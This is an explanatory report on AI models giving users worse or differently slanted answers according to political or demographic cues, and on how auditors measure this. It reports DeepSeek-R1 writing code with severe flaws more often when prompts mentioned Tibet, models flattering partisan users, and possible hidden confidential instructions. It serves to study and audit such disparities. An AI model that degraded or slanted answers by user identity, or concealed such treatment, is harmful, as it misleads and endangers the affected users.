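# Unequal Treatment of Users by AI Models According to Politics or Demographic Group

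## What it means for a model to treat some users worse

An AI model treats users unequally when it gives people of one political, national, ethnic or social group a worse answer than it gives others for the same request. The worse answer may contain more errors or be less safe to act on, and sometimes the model gives no answer.

Two programmers might ask a model for the same payment-processing script, one for a financial institution based in the USA and the other for the same kind of institution based in Tibet. Tibet is politically sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, but the code doesn't depend on that, so a good answer to one request is a good answer to the other. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security firm CrowdStrike sent prompts like these to DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found severe flaws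 in the code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

### Models, training and instructions

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train it on very large amounts of raw text, and it stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. At this stage it does not reliably answer questions. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany.

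Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on requests paired with good responses, and as few as a thousand pairs can teach it to follow instructions it has not seen before. People then rank several of its answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training steers the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. This process builds the raters' preferences and the guidelines they follow into the model's weights. It also teaches the model to agree with users, because raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy or accommodation.

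After a model is trained, the developer, or a business that builds a product on the model, can give it instructions in a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. The line about Tibet was in the system prompt. A refusal is an answer that declines the request, whether openly or by changing the subject.

### A definition of disparity

User-conditioned behaviour is any change in a model's answer caused by what it knows or infers about the user, with the request held fixed. The signal that sets off the change is an identity cue, such as a stated affiliation, a name, a dialect or a stored memory of an earlier chat. A disparity is something narrower, a measured difference between groups in how good the answers are:

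D = E[Q(x, a)] − E[Q(x, b)]

Here x is a request to which the user's group is irrelevant, a and b are two identity cues, and Q is the quality of the answer. If 75% of scripts are free of severe flaws under cue a and 80% under cue b, then D is −0.05, and group a does worse by five percentage points.

The E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs, which the definition uses because models choose their words partly at random. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of how ChatGPT responds to users' names, gives an example in which an ambiguous request for project ideas brings education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. Any single comparison of a woman's name with a man's then has a one-in-four chance of giving the woman education and the man engineering, which looks like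 a stereotype. The reverse pairing is just as likely, so the average difference is zero.

The result also depends on what Q measures. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice, no model refused any of eight identity groups, so the models would have seemed fair if Q had measured only access. The audit also compared tone, politeness and hedging, which can affect how far a reader trusts the advice. Sometimes D is small. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) gave models posts by people in distress, with and without a disclosed identity. Within each model, the rates of recognising suicide risk and of offering crisis resources differed by less than 2% between marginalised and majority identities. Risk recognition ranged from 50% to 98% across models, so choosing the right model would have helped a person in distress much more than hiding their identity.

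### Why "irrelevant" carries most of the weight

A good answer should often depend on who is asking. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests an American user, for whom the answer is brown, while someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white ball. Jin and colleagues define the effect of a user's background much as D does, as the difference in expected outcomes when the background changes but the meaning of the question stays the same. For free text, they compare whole distributions of answers. The football question shows a clear effect by that test, even though both users get the right answer. Jin and colleagues point out that such an effect is not in itself morally good or bad.

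In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a workable test for whether a user's group matters to the answer. They delete the identity from the request and check whether the information needed for the answer has changed. A model needs to know that a person is 70 to say which vaccines they should get, but not to tell them the boiling point of water. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the published rules for its models, similarly tells them to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details.

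A trait can be relevant to one party's goals but not to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Discrimination* describes a restaurant owner who would lose customers by hiring staff of a certain race, because the customers are racist. Race is then relevant to the owner's profits, but refusing to hire still looks like discrimination. A model's developer is in a comparable position. An answer about a contested subject may cause a scandal or, in China, trouble with the regulator, and a user's politics could well be relevant to that risk. If the developer's purposes counted, the definition would exclude almost every disparity. Relevance therefore has to mean relevance to what the user needs from the answer. Even then, it is not obvious whether someone's employer, mentioned weeks ago, should affect the answer to a question about how to vote.

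### Slant and bias against third parties

A political slant that every user gets differs from a disparity between users. If a chatbot favours one party in every conversation, swapping the user's identity changes nothing and D is zero, even if the slant is objectionable. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports on a comparison of six chatbots, some with clearer partisan slants than others.

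The reverse mistake is also possible, because an average can hide large differences in the answers that different users get. Timoneda imagines three systems whose answers about abortion are scored from 0 to 10. The first gives every user the same balanced answer. The second refuses to answer anyone, which scorers usually record as the midpoint. The third gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones. All three can average 5, so an audit that measures only the average cannot distinguish them.

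Researchers have studied bias against third parties for longer than bias against users. Third parties are people whom a model ranks or judges, such as job applicants and borrowers, whereas Eloundou and colleagues study fairness towards the person typing. In OpenAI's example of its own fairness rule, a user submits the same proof twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and the model should not give Mike 5 and Maria 4.5. The lower grade would harm the student, who is a third party because the user is presumably a teacher. The Tibetan payment script is a borderline case because the programmer makes the request but the institution is harmed. It belongs with unequal treatment of users because the programmer is asking on the institution's behalf.

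### Difference, harm and intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generically defines discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means. Some think it requires a motive, meaning that the trait was among somebody's reasons. Others think it requires only a cause, which they test for by asking whether the disadvantage would have happened without the trait. D is a causal test. It measures the effect of swapping the cue, and it can give the same number for a model that somebody sabotaged and a model that picked up an unlucky association from its training text.

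Adversarial treatment is a disparity that someone built in on purpose to disadvantage a group, so identifying it requires evidence of intent as well as of the disparity. CrowdStrike, for example, thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model specifically to write insecure code. A developer's published intentions do not establish how its model behaves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have, warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

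Harm is also distinct from worse treatment. Suppose the programmer who received the flawed script has a careful colleague who fixes the flaw before anyone uses the code. The answer was still worse, but the only damage was an hour's work. Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a sexist boss fires a woman who then finds a better-paid job. She lost out in one part of her life, but not overall. A test of a model records only the answer, not what happens afterwards, and Eloundou and colleagues say they cannot determine the real-world effects of the differences they measure.

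Some people think discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give someone's interests equal weight. On this view, unequal treatment can be wrong even if it hurts nobody. A developer who deliberately built a model to treat some users worse would be acting wrongly even if every affected user noticed the flaw and avoided harm. An accidental disparity that did no damage would be hard to call wrong, unless the developer had been careless about looking for it.

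### A threat model in five parts

In security engineering, a threat model describes who could do damage and how. A threat model for unequal treatment has to cover who could cause it, which cue triggers it, what harm follows, who can see it, and how many people are exposed.

The developer has the most ways to cause unequal treatment: it chooses the training text, writes the guidelines for raters, and can add a filter that blocks some requests before the model receives them. A business that deploys the model can cause it through a system prompt, and an outsider might tamper with text that later enters the training data. Unequal treatment can also arise without anyone intending it. Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

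Which users are treated worse depends on the cue that triggers the treatment. If the cue is a name, it affects everyone with that name, including people outside the group, but not group members with other names. It also has an effect only when the model has the user's name, which ChatGPT had in about 15% of chats in 2024, according to Eloundou and colleagues. The harm depends on what the user asks for. A poor restaurant recommendation and a security flaw in a payment system are both low-quality answers, but the flaw can also hurt customers who never used the model.

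Very few people can see any of this. OpenAI's rules have its models keep system prompts private by default, but forbid them to apply hidden instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user. If a developer allows only metric units and the user asks for miles, the model should admit that it can't answer in miles. But the rules make an exception for instructions explicitly marked confidential, and a business that meant to treat some of its users worse would presumably mark its instructions that way. This conflicts somewhat with the aim, stated in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), of AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape".

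Unequal treatment could affect a very large number of people. Timoneda cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI's and Google's systems, and CrowdStrike cites an estimate that up to 90% of software developers used AI coding tools in 2025. Any one disparity puts far fewer people at risk, because it affects only members of the group who use that model, and only when the model receives a cue to their identity.

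### Why one user cannot notice

Timoneda writes that such differences "exist only across conversations, never within the same one", so a user who is refused cannot know that someone else got an answer.

Comparing results with a friend would not help a user much in noticing worse treatment. Suppose a model writes flawed scripts 20% of the time for most people and 25% of the time for one group. A member of that group who asks for ten scripts should expect two and a half flawed ones instead of two, and will assume the tool is just unreliable. It would take roughly 1,100 scripts for that group, and as many for other users, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. But over a million scripts written for the group, the same difference produces 50,000 extra flawed ones.

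Researchers can compare the answers a person gets from ChatGPT with those the same person would get without its memories of them, which almost no user would think to check. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 American ChatGPT users just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each asked their own account the same election questions twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Audits of political information typically leave out this kind of personalisation.

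### Some invented hard cases

A model might give a child who asks why the sky is blue a shorter, simpler answer than it gives a physics student. This is user-conditioned behaviour, and it is probably good service, because age is relevant to how one explains something. If the short answer is true and leaves out nothing the child needs, it is no worse for the child. Developers can also announce such treatment openly, as in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which covers users aged 13 to 17. The treatment becomes bad if the model mistakes an adult with a serious question for a child.

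Suppose a villager asks how much pesticide to mix into a tank of water, and the model, inferring that the user lives in a remote village, answers in simple words but gives the wrong dose. The simple words may be welcome, but the correct dose doesn't depend on where the user lives, so the error is a dangerous disparity. The model can make this error even when it has the correct information. Zhang and colleagues tested 18 stated identities (none of them villagers) on one model and found that its accuracy on factual questions varied by up to 3.8%. Yet a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, could separate true from false answers about equally well for every identity, at 86 to 87%. The stated identity changed the model's answers even though the relevant information was still present inside the model.

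In another case, two partisans ask whether a tax cut paid for itself, and the model tells each of them what their side believes. If Q is the user's satisfaction, both score high and D is about zero. If Q is accuracy and the truth lies between the two answers, both may score equally badly, and D is still zero. D does not detect the problem because it compares the two groups with each other, when each partisan's answer needs to be compared with what the model tells a user who has revealed nothing. Jin and colleagues class echo chambers as a mixed case, pleasant for the user and bad for society.

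If a model refuses to write a stump speech for one party's campaigner but writes one for the rival party's campaigner, this looks like a disparity in availability, because the party is relevant to what the speech says but not to whether the campaigner gets help. However, the campaigners asked for different speeches, and the model might refuse to write the first party's speeches no matter who asks. That would be a slant shown equally to everyone, though the first campaigner would still be worse served. Having each campaigner request both speeches would show whether the refusals depend on which party the speech is for, which indicates a slant, or on who is asking, which means the model is treating users differently.

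Poorer service in a small language is the hardest of these cases to classify. The language is both an identity cue and the medium of the request, so changing it also changes the wording, and a comparison can only hold the meaning fixed. Users need the same information in any language, so the lower quality is a real disparity and may well harm people who rely on the answers. The most likely cause is that the model had less text to learn from, which doesn't require ill will. But scarcity doesn't explain every gap between languages. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English, even though Russian text is plentiful.

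## How a model comes to know who is asking

A model receives only text, some from the user and some from the product that runs the model. Any difference in how it treats people must come from something in that text.

### What users give away

The most direct way for a model to learn who is asking is for the user to say so, as in "I am a 16-year-old". *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated chats with three small open models in which the user stated an age, gender, race or class and then asked about neutral subjects. Six rounds later, the researchers could still recover this information from Llama 3.1's internal activity more than 90% of the time. For OLMo 2, the recovery rate for age had dropped to 67%. A statement can therefore affect an answer much later in a chat, though not reliably.

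Names are a less direct cue. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to recommend sports. It suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding ones.

Dialect and word choice are cues too, and writing style can change the advice a user gets. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models that refused openly racist requests still made discriminatory decisions based on dialect. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could already accurately infer demographic facts about writers from their essays alone.

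Users cannot avoid revealing the language they write in, but it is often only a rough clue to who they are. Someone who writes in Icelandic very probably has a link to Iceland, while Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries.

A model can also infer who a user is from the topic of conversation. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model infers that the user is French and gives the rate for the euro. This is helpful if the inference is correct, but the user could be a tourist from Brazil.

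### What the product adds

ChatGPT users can write what they want the model to know about them in a custom instructions box, and the product applies this text to every conversation. The memory feature requires less effort from the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, describe its two parts as saved memories, which are facts the system keeps for later, and chat history, which is made up of insights it gathers from past conversations. Memory was on by default, and OpenAI's help pages did not explain how the system selected or combined what it recalled.

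Memory lets a model accumulate weak cues about a user. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that personal details in everyday conversations can combine to reveal things users do not expect. Some developers want models to be better at making such inferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) is a personalisation dataset with more than 20,000 preferences that simulated users reveal only indirectly, over long chat histories.

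The last source of information about the user is the deployer's system prompt. A shop or bank may know its customers' ages and addresses and can pass any of this to the model in one sentence. Choi and colleagues built training data from such sentences, for example "The user is a mother of 2 children".

### Guessing from a neutral question

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested whether models will name a user's group when the question offers no evidence of it. They took 212 everyday questions from six fields, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before a cruise, and left out any with names, pronouns or cultural references. They then had 18 models infer each asker's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. The response rate for an attribute is the share of questions for which the model names a group:

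response rate = questions with a named group / all questions

The questions contain no evidence about who is asking, so Panda and colleagues treat a guess rate of zero as correct. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed close to 100% of the time across the attributes, while GPT-5 almost always abstained. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender but guessed education for over 95% of questions. Most models guessed much the same kind of person: white, urban, well-off, educated and usually male.

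The prompt behind these rates told models to "decide on the best options" and listed two options per attribute, with no "unknown". A person given the same two options would probably pick one too. The rates measure how readily a model guesses when asked, which is weak evidence of what it does unprompted. When a second prompt forbade stereotyping and told models to answer "Unknown" if they had no clear clues, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, though some about education remained.

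Panda and colleagues also looked for signs of these guesses in ordinary answers. They compared a model's answer to the plain question with its answers to the same question for a man and for a woman. GPT-4.1 Mini had labelled 157 askers male and 53 female. Its plain answers were slightly closer to the man's version when it had guessed "male" (an average distance of 0.93, against 0.96 for the woman's) and to the woman's version when it had guessed "female" (0.95, against 0.97 for the man's).

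Panda and colleagues interpret this as silent personalisation, which is possible. But if a model associates a question with men, it may add material when told the asker is a woman. Her answer would then differ more from the plain answer than a man's would, even if the plain answer assumed nothing about the asker.

### Politics that the user never stated

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave GPT-4o real evidence of a user's politics. Using three new ChatGPT accounts, they created one persona with typical Republican views on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and another with the opposite, typically Democratic views. Neither persona named a party. Each had two versions, one that supplied the views through custom instructions and one through memory. A fifth, neutral version supplied no views. They then asked the model the same eight questions under each version, mostly on other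 subjects.

When the Republican persona with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing the border barriers and enforcing immigration law, although none of the four statements had mentioned immigration. It suggested automatic voter registration and climate action to the Democratic counterpart. ChatGPT had extended four opinions into something close to a party platform. When asked whether voter registration should be necessary, it discussed problems with the current system for both Democratic versions but neither Republican one. This omission is the closest the study comes to finding a disparity, because voters of either party might need the information. The researchers did not check the answers for accuracy.

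Memory shaped the answers much as custom instructions did, with no consistent difference. Getting the views into memory was harder. ChatGPT saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they tried discussing the views with it. For the Democratic persona, it saved a view on abortion after eight prompts, then support for diversity programmes after a single sentence. For the Republican persona, it responded with counterarguments through 20 prompts against diversity programmes and ten on vaccination, and saved those views only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember them. This could be a political difference in what the system retains, but with one account per side it could also be chance.

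The evidence for different answers is suggestive, too. The researchers asked six of the eight questions only once per version, and models vary their answers anyway. They also measured how many distinct words two answers share, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words in the two answers. The two Republican versions averaged 0.23, while Republican and Democratic versions that used the same feature averaged 0.24. By this measure, two sets of answers for the same Republican were no more alike than answers for a Republican and a Democrat. The case for personalisation depends on the researchers' reading of the content, and the immigration example is the most persuasive part of it.

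### Reading the model's picture of the user

A model's answers give only indirect evidence of what it has inferred about the user. Researchers call these inferences the "user model". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the user model may include protected attributes that people would want to know about or adjust. Researchers look for it with the probes that Zhang and colleagues used to separate true answers from false ones.

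At each layer of its network, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, h. Researchers write conversations in which they know the user's group, record h for each one, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the sign of w·h + b predicts the group. They then test this classifier, called a probe, on new conversations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this for four open models with 2,500 synthetic dialogues. They included decoys, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so that the probe had to distinguish the user from other people. The probes were trained only on explicit statements of the user's group, but they also responded to hints. When users mentioned only their occupation, the gender probe's output for the Chinese model Qwen3 closely followed the real share of women in that occupation, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

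A model might hold such information without using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add a multiple of a group's direction v to the model's activity h while it is writing, so that h becomes h + αv. A larger α makes the change stronger. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with the direction for race, the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from shifted between Nigeria and France.

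High probe scores can mislead because a probe may detect only what the text already makes obvious. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined an influential set of 2024 probes that predicted users' age, gender, education and class from Llama-2-Chat's internal activations with 94–98% accuracy. A simple classifier using only counts of short word sequences in the conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays that deliberately revealed these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them internally.

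Real conversations are much harder for a probe trained on explicit cues. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, following Neplenbroek and colleagues' approach. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its score on Llama 3.1 fell from 0.99 on explicit cues to 0.43 on natural conversations.

Their own method compresses h into 128 numbers and inserts them into a copy of the model that was not given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the copy answers questions about the user as the original does. Editing the numbers changed Llama's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering, but it also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Holmov and colleagues found that changing the intent a model attributes to its user can change whether the model refuses a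 request.

Choi and colleagues compared what a model assumes about its users with the facts about real people. They trained a decoder, a second model that answers questions about the original model's internal activity. For the smallest version of Llama 3.1, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, against 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. They also inferred which gender the model had assumed by asking it for things like an imaginary obituary of the user and checking whom it described. The decoder matched that assumed gender more often, 73% of the time. The assumptions that guide a model's answers can evidently be quite wrong about the person.

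### Would a blind model be fair?

If identity cues cause unequal treatment, an obvious remedy is to hide them from the model. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A model can treat two groups differently only if its input distinguishes them.
2. Deleting users' identities makes the inputs indistinguishable.
3. Nobody needs the deleted information to get a good answer.

A model needs something to distinguish people by. If two users' inputs are identical, each possible answer is as likely for one as for the other, and D is zero for any request to which their group is irrelevant.

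Deleting a user's identity from a conversation is difficult because proxies carry the same information, and removing them all would mean removing most of what people talk about. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women in an equally mixed population share some hobby. From the hobby alone, a model can infer with 80% confidence that the user is a man. With two such cues that are independent within each gender, the confidence rises to 94%, since 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94, and with three it exceeds 98%. Being a football fan can similarly hint at a user's politics.

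Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. But when they used a favourite sport as a proxy for gender, placing it in the system prompt as if from memory, the model's advice followed gender stereotypes. It recommended stereotypically male occupations in 83% of cases for male-associated sports and 63% for female-associated ones.

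Trying to remove a model's internal information about the user has not worked well either. Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models' internal activity towards a state that represented "no information" about the user. When they then asked for stories or advice that depended on the user's background, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Steering towards an identity that the user had stated was highly effective, so it seems easier to correct a model's assumptions about a user than to remove them.

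Even ordinary requests, such as the one about vaccines, can require information about the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that health advice should not change with gender unless the disease is gender-specific. This is a sensible presumption, but a safe dose can also depend on pregnancy. Someone who asks where to renew a driving licence needs an answer for their own country. Choi and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that personalisation is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it.

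A model that couldn't tell who was asking would also still have to make assumptions about its users. Choi and colleagues found that their model assumed users were in the USA when it had no other information. A user in Kenya who asked how to renew a licence would then get the same American instructions as a user in Ohio, so identical treatment would help only the user in Ohio.

Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that a model should retain what users say about themselves but should not guess the rest from stereotypes. This aim is narrower than keeping the model blind to who is asking, and more promising.

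### When the guess is wrong

A model acts on the group it infers, so people can receive treatment meant for a group they don't belong to. In one of Neplenbroek and colleagues' examples, a man talks about clothing design and the model takes him for a woman. Even after users had stated their gender, when the conversation turned to hobbies and tastes associated with another gender, probes on Llama 3.1 gave the wrong one up to 38.6% of the time.

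Holmov and colleagues showed that probes like these can mislead, but for one model, Gemma 2, the answers changed along with the probe results. When it gave advice or wrote stories for such users, mentions of the wrong gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points. Asking "What is my gender?" generally did not expose the error, so users cannot reliably check what a model assumes about them by asking it.

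*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more alarming mistake in an early training version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. Anthropic researchers investigated with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In one conversation involving suicide and self-harm, the idea that the user's first language was Russian kept recurring in the translations, and the model replied in Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the idea appeared before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

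The tool's output often contains made-up details, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. A reply in another language would have been useless to a person in crisis who reads only English.

When a model guesses wrongly about who belongs to a group, most of the people it harms can be non-members. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users belong to a group that a model treats worse, and that the model correctly identifies 80 of them but also mistakes 90 of the other 900 for members. Of the 170 people who get worse answers, more than half are non-members, while 20 members are treated like everyone else. An audit that compared actual members with non-members would also understate the gap between the answers the model gives to people it takes for members and those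 it gives to everyone else. It would find only 70% of that gap, because 80% of members and 10% of non-members get the worse treatment.

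## How to measure unequal treatment

Researchers measure unequal treatment with a paired-prompt test. They send a model the same request many times, change only the cue to the user's identity, and compare the answers. The method comes from research on hiring. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names, like Emily or Greg, had a 50% higher callback rate than those with distinctly black-sounding names, like Lakisha or Jamal.

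Unequal treatment is easier to test for in a language model than in an employer. An employer who receives identical CVs under two names will notice, but a model with its memory feature off has no access to earlier conversations, so an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times.

### The test, step by step

Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding assistant writes less secure websites for mosques than for churches. The auditor first chooses requests where it should not matter whether the site is for a mosque or a church, such as a login page or a donation form. A page of service times would be a bad choice because mosques and churches need different schedules.

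Each request then gets one extra sentence, either "I run the website of a mosque" or "I run the website of a church", in the same place and with the same wording around it. If one version were also longer or more polite, that could explain a difference in the answers.

The test also needs two controls. The first is a baseline with no cue. If 15% of the mosques' pages and 10% of the churches' pages have a severe security flaw, the baseline shows whether mosques get worse service than usual or churches get better service. The second is an irrelevant cue, such as "I run the website of a chess club", because any extra sentence might change the code. If 15% of the chess club's pages also have a severe flaw, mosques are getting the same service as the chess club, and the difference to explain is the churches' lower rate.

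In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) used both controls when they put political survey questions to six models. Without a cue, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70–77% of the most partisan questions. That share moved by no more than five percentage points when the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, but fell by 28 to 62 points when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Adding a sentence to the prompt therefore can't by itself explain the fall. However, the researcher cue is a weaker control than it looks, because the models mostly assumed that a researcher was asking anyway. A cue like "I'm a keen gardener" would have been a better control.

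Next, the auditor sends every version many times, each time in a new conversation, and shuffles the order in case the developer updates the model partway through. Eloundou and colleagues point out that this works only for the first message of a real chat, because a different reply from the model might have led the user to write a different second message.

The scorer, whether a person or a judge model, should not know which cue produced each answer. In code, the assistant may well have written a word like "mosque" into the page, so the auditor has to replace it with a neutral placeholder before scoring. The auditor compares the failure rates only after this blind scoring.

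### What to score

An auditor can test a web page for security flaws by scanning or attacking it, and can check a factual answer against the correct one. Length is the easiest to measure, but a longer answer isn't necessarily better. To measure stance and tone, an auditor needs a rating scale and someone to apply it.

The scale can easily be too loose or too strict. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives an example of each. A test that compared only the length of two answers would miss more persuasive language in one of them. A test that required words like "although" to appear in the same position in both answers would fail nearly every model.

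Audits define refusal differently, so their refusal rates are often not comparable. Most count a refusal only when the model openly declines to answer, which is rare. Timoneda also counts answers that discuss a question without taking a position on it. By that definition, a model that sets out both sides of the abortion debate has refused, although many people would call that a good answer.

Leaving refusals out of the scoring can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model answers 90% of one group's questions and 60% of another's, and 10% of its answers to each group are wrong. An auditor who scores only the answers will find the same error rate for both groups, but the first group gets correct answers to 81% of its questions and the second to only 54%.

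The auditor also has to report each group separately, because a model that flatters both sides has the same average stance as a balanced one. Timoneda illustrated this with imagined systems and found a real case in two releases of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. The average position stayed flat between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but the newer release no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion and still accommodated conservatives.

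Averaging over different kinds of request can also hide unequal treatment. Eloundou and colleagues detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to randomly chosen English requests. The rate was above 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to write a story.

### How many answers a test needs

The number of answers depends on two choices. One is the chance of a false alarm that the auditor will accept, usually 5%. The other is the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, usually 80%. For each group the auditor then needs

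n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers, where p and q are the two failure rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. For failure rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 680. Halving the difference to 2.5 points nearly quadruples it. An auditor who collected only 100 pages for each group would miss the five-point difference about four times out of five, so a finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is weak evidence of equal treatment.

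The auditor may well want to test more than mosques. Comparing eight kinds of organisation with the baseline on 15 kinds of page makes 120 comparisons. Even if the model treated every group alike, about six of these would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and if the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be over 99%. To reduce this risk, Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.04%. z₁ then rises to 3.53, and the auditor needs about 1,660 answers per group. With only 680, the power would fall to about 23%.

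Auditors can save effort by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as leads to check on fresh data. Timoneda preregistered his experiment, meaning he put the plan on record before collecting the data, which makes it hard to pick a flattering comparison afterwards. Auditors who don't know which cue to look for can't limit the test to one main comparison.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated answers to one task are not. If the auditor requests the same login page 680 times under each cue, the result will be precise for that login page, but donation forms might be quite different. With T tasks and m answers to each task under each cue, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

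s²/T + 2e²/(Tm)

Here s² is how much the cue's effect varies from task to task, and e² is the random variation between answers to the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. Suppose the cue's effect typically varies by ten percentage points between tasks. With 680 tasks answered once under each cue, the gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Ten tasks answered 68 times each under each cue give the same number of answers, but the standard error is about 3.6 points, so the auditor could easily miss a five-point difference.

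### Errors by the judge

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most auditors use a judge model, which makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that a judge is right 91% of the time, on secure and insecure pages alike. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will report a rate of

0.91p + 0.09(1 − p) = 0.09 + 0.82p

The 0.09 is the same for both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other removes it and leaves 0.82 of the true gap. True failure rates of 10% and 15% are measured as 17.2% and 21.3%, a gap of 4.1 points instead of 5. Because the gap is smaller and there is more noise, the auditor needs about 1,450 answers per group instead of 680.

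These errors make a real difference harder to find but don't create one. Errors that depend on the cue can create a false difference. Suppose that pages for mosques and churches both fail 10% of the time and the judge catches 91% of insecure pages for each, but it wrongly flags 14% of secure pages for mosques and only 9% for churches. The measured failure rates would be 21.7% and 17.2%, a gap of 4.5 points even though the true rates are equal. An auditor can detect such errors by checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts by hand, separately for each cue.

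Removing the cue before scoring prevents the problem for code, but not for a political essay, because the essay's content reveals which side it supports. For political tests, the main safeguard is to compare judges with one another and with people. Timoneda used two judge models from different developers and validated their scores against human coding. Eloundou and colleagues found that their judge sometimes detected differences that people did not. Its ratings matched people's closely on gender stereotypes but less closely on racial ones, so the results on race deserve less confidence.

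Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge in its test of political even-handedness. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, and with another Claude model 94% of the time. Agreement in a similar exercise with human graders was only 85%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. Two judges who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

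Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which Claude and GPT-5 both judged pairs of answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed such pairs. The two judges' scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4, so how even-handed that model looks depends partly on which judge is used.

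### Changing the slant of the question

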